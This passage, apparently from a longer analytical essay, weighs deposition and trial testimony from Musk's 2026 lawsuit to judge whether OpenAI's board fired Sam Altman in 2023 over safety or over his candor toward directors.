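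Much of Sutskever's memo was secondhand. Murati supplied most or all of the screenshots, as well as the Y Combinator story, which she had heard from Lightcap. Sutskever didn't check the story with Lightcap, and he didn't ask Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo. "I fully believed the information that Mira was giving me," he testified. He had suggested in the memo that the directors speak to several other people, including McGrew, but he didn't know whether they had. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge."

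This seriously weakens the memo as evidence of whether Altman lied. It matters much less for motive, because Sutskever could have acted on a false story as long as he believed it. But if Murati supplied the material, the memo's choice of episodes may reflect her grievances more than his, and he may have had worries about safety that she had no screenshots for.

Sutskever's choice of readers makes it less likely that he cared mainly about safety and led with Altman's dishonesty because it was easier to prove. He was writing in secret to three people, two of whom, Toner and McCauley, had a background in effective altruism. If he thought Altman was reckless with a dangerous technology, he had little reason to hide it from them.

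By his account, he had wanted to remove Altman for at least a year. That wish predated most of the events people have used to explain it, including the creation of the Superalignment team and, by about two weeks, the release of ChatGPT. He added in court that he had discussed removing Altman with Murati "for a long time", Reuters reported.

Sutskever's messages from 2022 don't suggest that he thought OpenAI was moving too fast. Heath quotes a text to Murati and others in which Sutskever worried that the company was treating open-source releases as "a side show" and "def not going far enough to really hurt stability". He meant Stability AI, a rival that gave its models away. Murati, by contrast, objected to rushing out a model "in a couple of weeks at any cost" because a competitor was about to release something similar. That October, Sutskever also wrote that he felt "betrayed" by Reid Hoffman,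 an early OpenAI investor who had founded a competing laboratory. Sutskever's two messages fit badly with the idea that he spent that year looking for a way to slow the company down, though they don't sum up his views, and he could have wanted to beat rivals and still been frightened of AGI.

A second memo, about Brockman, could change this account of the motives. In October 2025 Musk's lawyers didn't have a copy, and Sutskever's lawyers said they had not been obliged to hand one over.

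### Other records from the time

Murati had put her complaints to Altman in writing on 30 September 2022. Field quotes the document at length in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. Murati wrote that "constant panic" about projects and people was producing "chaos and churn", and that OpenAI's approach in practice was to "do-everything and do it fast". She also recorded Altman's view that the company had to reach $100 million in revenue and that it "didn't matter how".

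That last complaint sounds a little like Leike's line about shiny products, which came twenty months later. However, Murati wanted Altman to get better information, go through official channels and bring his concerns directly to her. Her aim was a more orderly company, and nothing in the passages Field quotes is about the risks of AI.

Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo signed the document removing Altman on 16 November 2023, the day before they told him. That Sunday, under heavy pressure to reverse the decision, they issued a statement more specific than Friday's announcement. They defended the firing as "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI" and said Altman's behavior and "lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company. Toner gave the same explanation in almost the same words when she resigned ten days later, so she didn't invent it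 after losing.

The statement also helps clarify Sutskever's ambiguous remark to staff that the board was "doing its duty to the mission". The directors said in the statement that they defended the mission by supervising the chief executive, and that he had made this impossible. Sutskever could easily have meant the same, since he had just sent them 52 pages about lying.

The directors wrote that statement for the public. On Sunday night and Monday morning, Murati privately exchanged 78 text messages with Altman while she was talking to the board. She told him, "They've walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you". Later, when he asked about sending the employees' letter, she replied that it wouldn't matter, because the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and just didn't want his "hand on agi".

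This message is the best support for the safety explanation in the 2023 records. Murati wrote it privately, within hours of hearing the directors' reasons, and she had no obvious cause to exaggerate their interest in AGI. It suggests that the directors were thinking about who would control a very powerful technology, which people don't usually bring up about a boss who is merely disorganized, so it is fairly good evidence against a pure management explanation. It is much weaker evidence that their motive was safety rather than candor, because a director who thought Altman was a liar would also not have wanted him controlling AGI. The phrase is also Murati's paraphrase, written in a hurried text to a man she was trying to help.

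### What Murati, Toner and McCauley said under oath

On 6 May 2026 jurors watched a recording of Murati's deposition, which Peters describes in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*. Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go through the deployment safety board. A lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth, and she answered, "No." She had checked with Kwon and found that Kwon's account and Altman's "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the review.

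Murati gave a firsthand account of the episode, which Sutskever had only heard about. Her account also makes it much less important as a safety failure. If the model was GPT-4 Turbo, as it appears to have been, then by her account it did go through the review, and the remaining charge is that Altman told her something untrue.

Molo, one of Musk's lawyers, asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely said that none was required. According to The Mendocino Voice, Schizer replied that no board could accept this, even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer was Musk's paid expert and was commenting on assumed facts, one of which conflicts with Murati's testimony. But his answer shows how a director could object to the conduct without believing that the model was dangerous.

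Murati said her own criticism of Altman was "completely management related". According to a Business Insider report quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, she said her issue was not about safety: "it is about Sam creating chaos." She said he would say one thing to one person and something completely different to another.

Murati had reasons to put it this way. She had supported Altman's return, had helped to turn down the Superalignment team's requests for compute, and now ran her own company, so she would gain little by saying that she had seen a safety problem and then helped to bring him back. But her 2022 document supports her account, because it contains the same kind of complaints. She also had no vote, so the board's motive depends on how the directors interpreted her evidence. Toner testified that the concerns Murati and Sutskever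 raised had materially advanced the directors' own concerns.

Toner said there was "no one single cause", which does not rule out safety as a motive, although the pattern she described was about honesty and oversight. She testified that the process started when Sutskever approached her with his concerns (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

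Toner's examples show a struggle over the board that had been going on for months. In April 2023 Altman emailed the directors to suggest that D'Angelo step down because Quora's chatbot product, Poe, gave him a conflict of interest. The directors had already agreed that the test for a conflict was close involvement with a company training its own competing models. Toner thought D'Angelo's case plainly didn't meet that test, since Poe only used other companies' models. She concluded that Altman and Brockman were "searching for an excuse" to remove D'Angelo because he had begun to supervise the company more actively.

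Toner also described Altman's proposal to give several hundred thousand dollars to the campaign of Will Hurd, a former congressman whom he expected to rejoin the board. She, McCauley and D'Angelo objected, and he dropped the idea. Toner called it "a sign of total disregard for the board's independence". The dispute can be explained without any disagreement about AI risk. It also came before her paper praising Anthropic, so the paper could not have caused it.

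Toner wasn't surprised that nobody had told her about ChatGPT, because she "was used to the board not being very informed". *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, by Robertson, Lopatto and Field, reports that she said this led her to believe Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role". Shivon Zilis, who was also a director when ChatGPT came out, testified that the whole board had expressed "extreme concern" about the lack of notice. Zilis has close personal ties to Musk, but she and Toner broadly agree on this point.

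One dispute in Toner's testimony was about safety. The directors had discussed adding an AI safety expert to the board and considered four researchers, Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. Toner agreed that Altman had dragged his feet and had contributed to the deadlock. He generally proposed people with "more of a commercial startup background". The directors might have resented this because they wanted more expertise on the dangers of AI, because a new director would have shifted the balance of votes, or, quite possibly, for both reasons.

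### McCauley's six incidents

McCauley's deposition contains the fullest list of specific grievances. A lawyer raised six incidents and asked her whether each was among the reasons for the firing, and she agreed each time. The table's last two columns show whether each incident concerned safety and whether the complaint was that Altman had said something false or failed to tell people something.

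| Incident put to McCauley | Concerned safety? | False statement or omission? |
|---|---|---|
| Altman delayed adding an AI safety expert to the board | Yes | No |
| He said the safety board had approved all three GPT-4 enhancements | Yes | Yes |
| He did not disclose that a GPT-4 test in India lacked joint safety review | Yes | Yes |
| He did not tell the board before releasing ChatGPT | Not mainly | Yes |
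| He misreported McCauley's view on whether Toner should leave | No | Yes |
| He said lawyers had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from safety review | Yes | Yes |

Four of the six incidents concern safety, more than WilmerHale's summary or Shear's postscript would suggest. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* also counts the India test among the red flags that led to the firing. But five of the six incidents, including three of the four about safety, are complaints about false or missing information. The exception is the delay over the expert, and McCauley said only that it had "exacerbated our concerns".

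We shouldn't rely too heavily on these counts, because a lawyer chose the six incidents and McCauley mostly answered "Yes". The list may reflect what was useful in the lawsuit more than what weighed most with her in 2023. The incidents also aren't all independently sourced. When the lawyer asked her about GPT-4 Turbo, she said "we saw screenshots to that effect", and those had presumably come from Murati by way of Sutskever. Sutskever, McCauley and Murati all described that incident under oath, but only Murati had been present.

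McCauley told the court that the directors had "buckets of concerns" about Altman: resistance to oversight, lies, and the worries that senior leaders had brought to them. She said they had also heard that other people at the company were copying his dishonesty. The directors were losing confidence in their oversight, she said, just when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher", though she did not list safety as a separate concern.

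McCauley's testimony probably comes closest to reconciling the safety and candor explanations. By her account, the directors fired Altman because they couldn't believe him, and they found this intolerable partly because of what the company was building. She might have tolerated the same behavior for longer at a company that made ordinary software.

Altman agrees with the directors who fired him about what they accused him of. According to Quartz (2026), he testified that the firing was an "incredible betrayal" and that the directors gave little justification beyond saying he had been less than forthcoming with them. He rejects that claim, and told the jury that he considers himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

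### Did the directors share a cause?

Sutskever's testimony makes it hard to believe that the four directors who removed Altman had enough in common to be a safety faction. Only weeks before the vote, Sutskever had supported removing Toner and had discussed the idea with Altman. He and Toner seldom spoke, so their quick alliance probably rested more on a shared complaint about Altman than on a shared view of AI risk.

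D'Angelo's motives remain the least clear, but other people's accounts describe some of what he did. He probably asked Sutskever for the screenshots. After investors questioned him about the OpenAI Startup Fund at a dinner, he wrote to the board about it, and the directors learned from the replies that Altman owned it. Someone had tried to remove D'Angelo seven months before the vote. On the Sunday after the firing, Altman texted Murati that D'Angelo was "trying to get the board to agree to a configuration", apparently one that would bring Altman back. These accounts suggest that D'Angelo was concerned about conflicts of interest and control, and was willing to bargain. He may also have worried about safety, but nobody has produced a record of it.

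The main evidence on the other side is the proposal to merge with Anthropic, which only Sutskever opposed. Sutskever testified that Toner told the other directors about it on a call that weekend. They then held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, who were excited by the idea but raised practical obstacles. The discussions lasted "extremely briefly". To critics, this looks like proof that Toner and her allies had always wanted to hand OpenAI to Anthropic, whose caution she had praised in print.

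The timing doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The proposal came after the firing, and Sutskever didn't know whether Toner or Anthropic had made the first approach. By then the directors were facing a revolt and needed someone to run the company. The Amodeis knew OpenAI well and had left it distrusting Altman, which gave directors who had just fired him for dishonesty their own reasons to favor them as leaders. OpenAI also had an interest in how the merger talks looked. Its lawyer raised them at the deposition after questioning Sutskever about Toner's links to people connected with Anthropic.

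Still, most boards would never consider giving their company to a competitor two days after firing its chief executive. The directors' willingness to consider it suggests that they cared more about how AGI was developed than about OpenAI's survival as a business. Toner's remark that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission also suggests this. The talks, like Murati's text about Altman's "hand on agi", are evidence that the mission mattered to Toner, McCauley and perhaps D'Angelo. They are weaker evidence that any of them voted to fire Altman because he was releasing AI too quickly.

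### What the jury decided

In May 2026, the jury in Musk's case found that he had sued too late. It did not rule on why the directors had fired Altman or whether he had lied to them. The firing came up at trial mainly because it bore on Altman's honesty and on how OpenAI was run. The verdict therefore doesn't prove that the old board was wrong or confirm the damaging testimony about Altman.

The jurors also didn't see some of the evidence most debated outside the courtroom. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers barred OpenAI's witnesses from saying that a prominent law firm had independently investigated the firing. She also excluded the press release about the findings of that firm, WilmerHale, because admitting it would have required "a mini-trial on the investigation itself".

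The judge excluded a former OpenAI executive's posts from 17 May 2024 explaining why he had left, almost certainly Leike's thread. The posts were hearsay, meaning statements made outside court and offered as proof of what they assert, and Musk's lawyers had no other relevant use for them. These rulings were about what a jury may hear, not whether WilmerHale or Leike was right, so a historian can still use both sources.

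McCauley had doubted that Taylor, who oversaw the WilmerHale review, could be impartial about Altman, which is a separate reason to treat the review's summary with caution. She recalled that Taylor had mentioned his long acquaintance with Altman when D'Angelo interviewed him as a possible director. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers. The dispute matters less than it did in 2024 because the directors' testimony now supports the summary's central finding about lost trust. But the same testimony suggests that the summary oversimplified when it said the decision "did not arise out of" concerns about product safety.

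### What the departures add to this evidence

In May 2024, Salib and others had to infer from the departures that the directors had probably seen something wrong with OpenAI's handling of safety. That inference is no longer necessary, because the directors knew about the unapproved GPT-4 enhancements and the India test, and had screenshots about GPT-4 Turbo, before they voted. Later resignations by people who were not part of the board's discussions add little certainty about what the directors knew.

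It is still unclear whether the missing reviews troubled the directors more than Altman's statements about those reviews. The 2024 departures offer almost no evidence on this point, since researchers had reason to leave either way. Private notes from the autumn of 2023 or a full account from D'Angelo would help.

The departures are still evidence about whether the directors' complaint was accurate. Leike's objection to Altman's claim that the safety teams had been "looped in" on his chip plans closely resembles Murati's objection to his claim about the lawyers and GPT-4 Turbo. Leike had called for the board to resign, so his similar complaint makes it more likely that Toner and McCauley were describing a real problem, though it doesn't show how much that problem influenced their votes.
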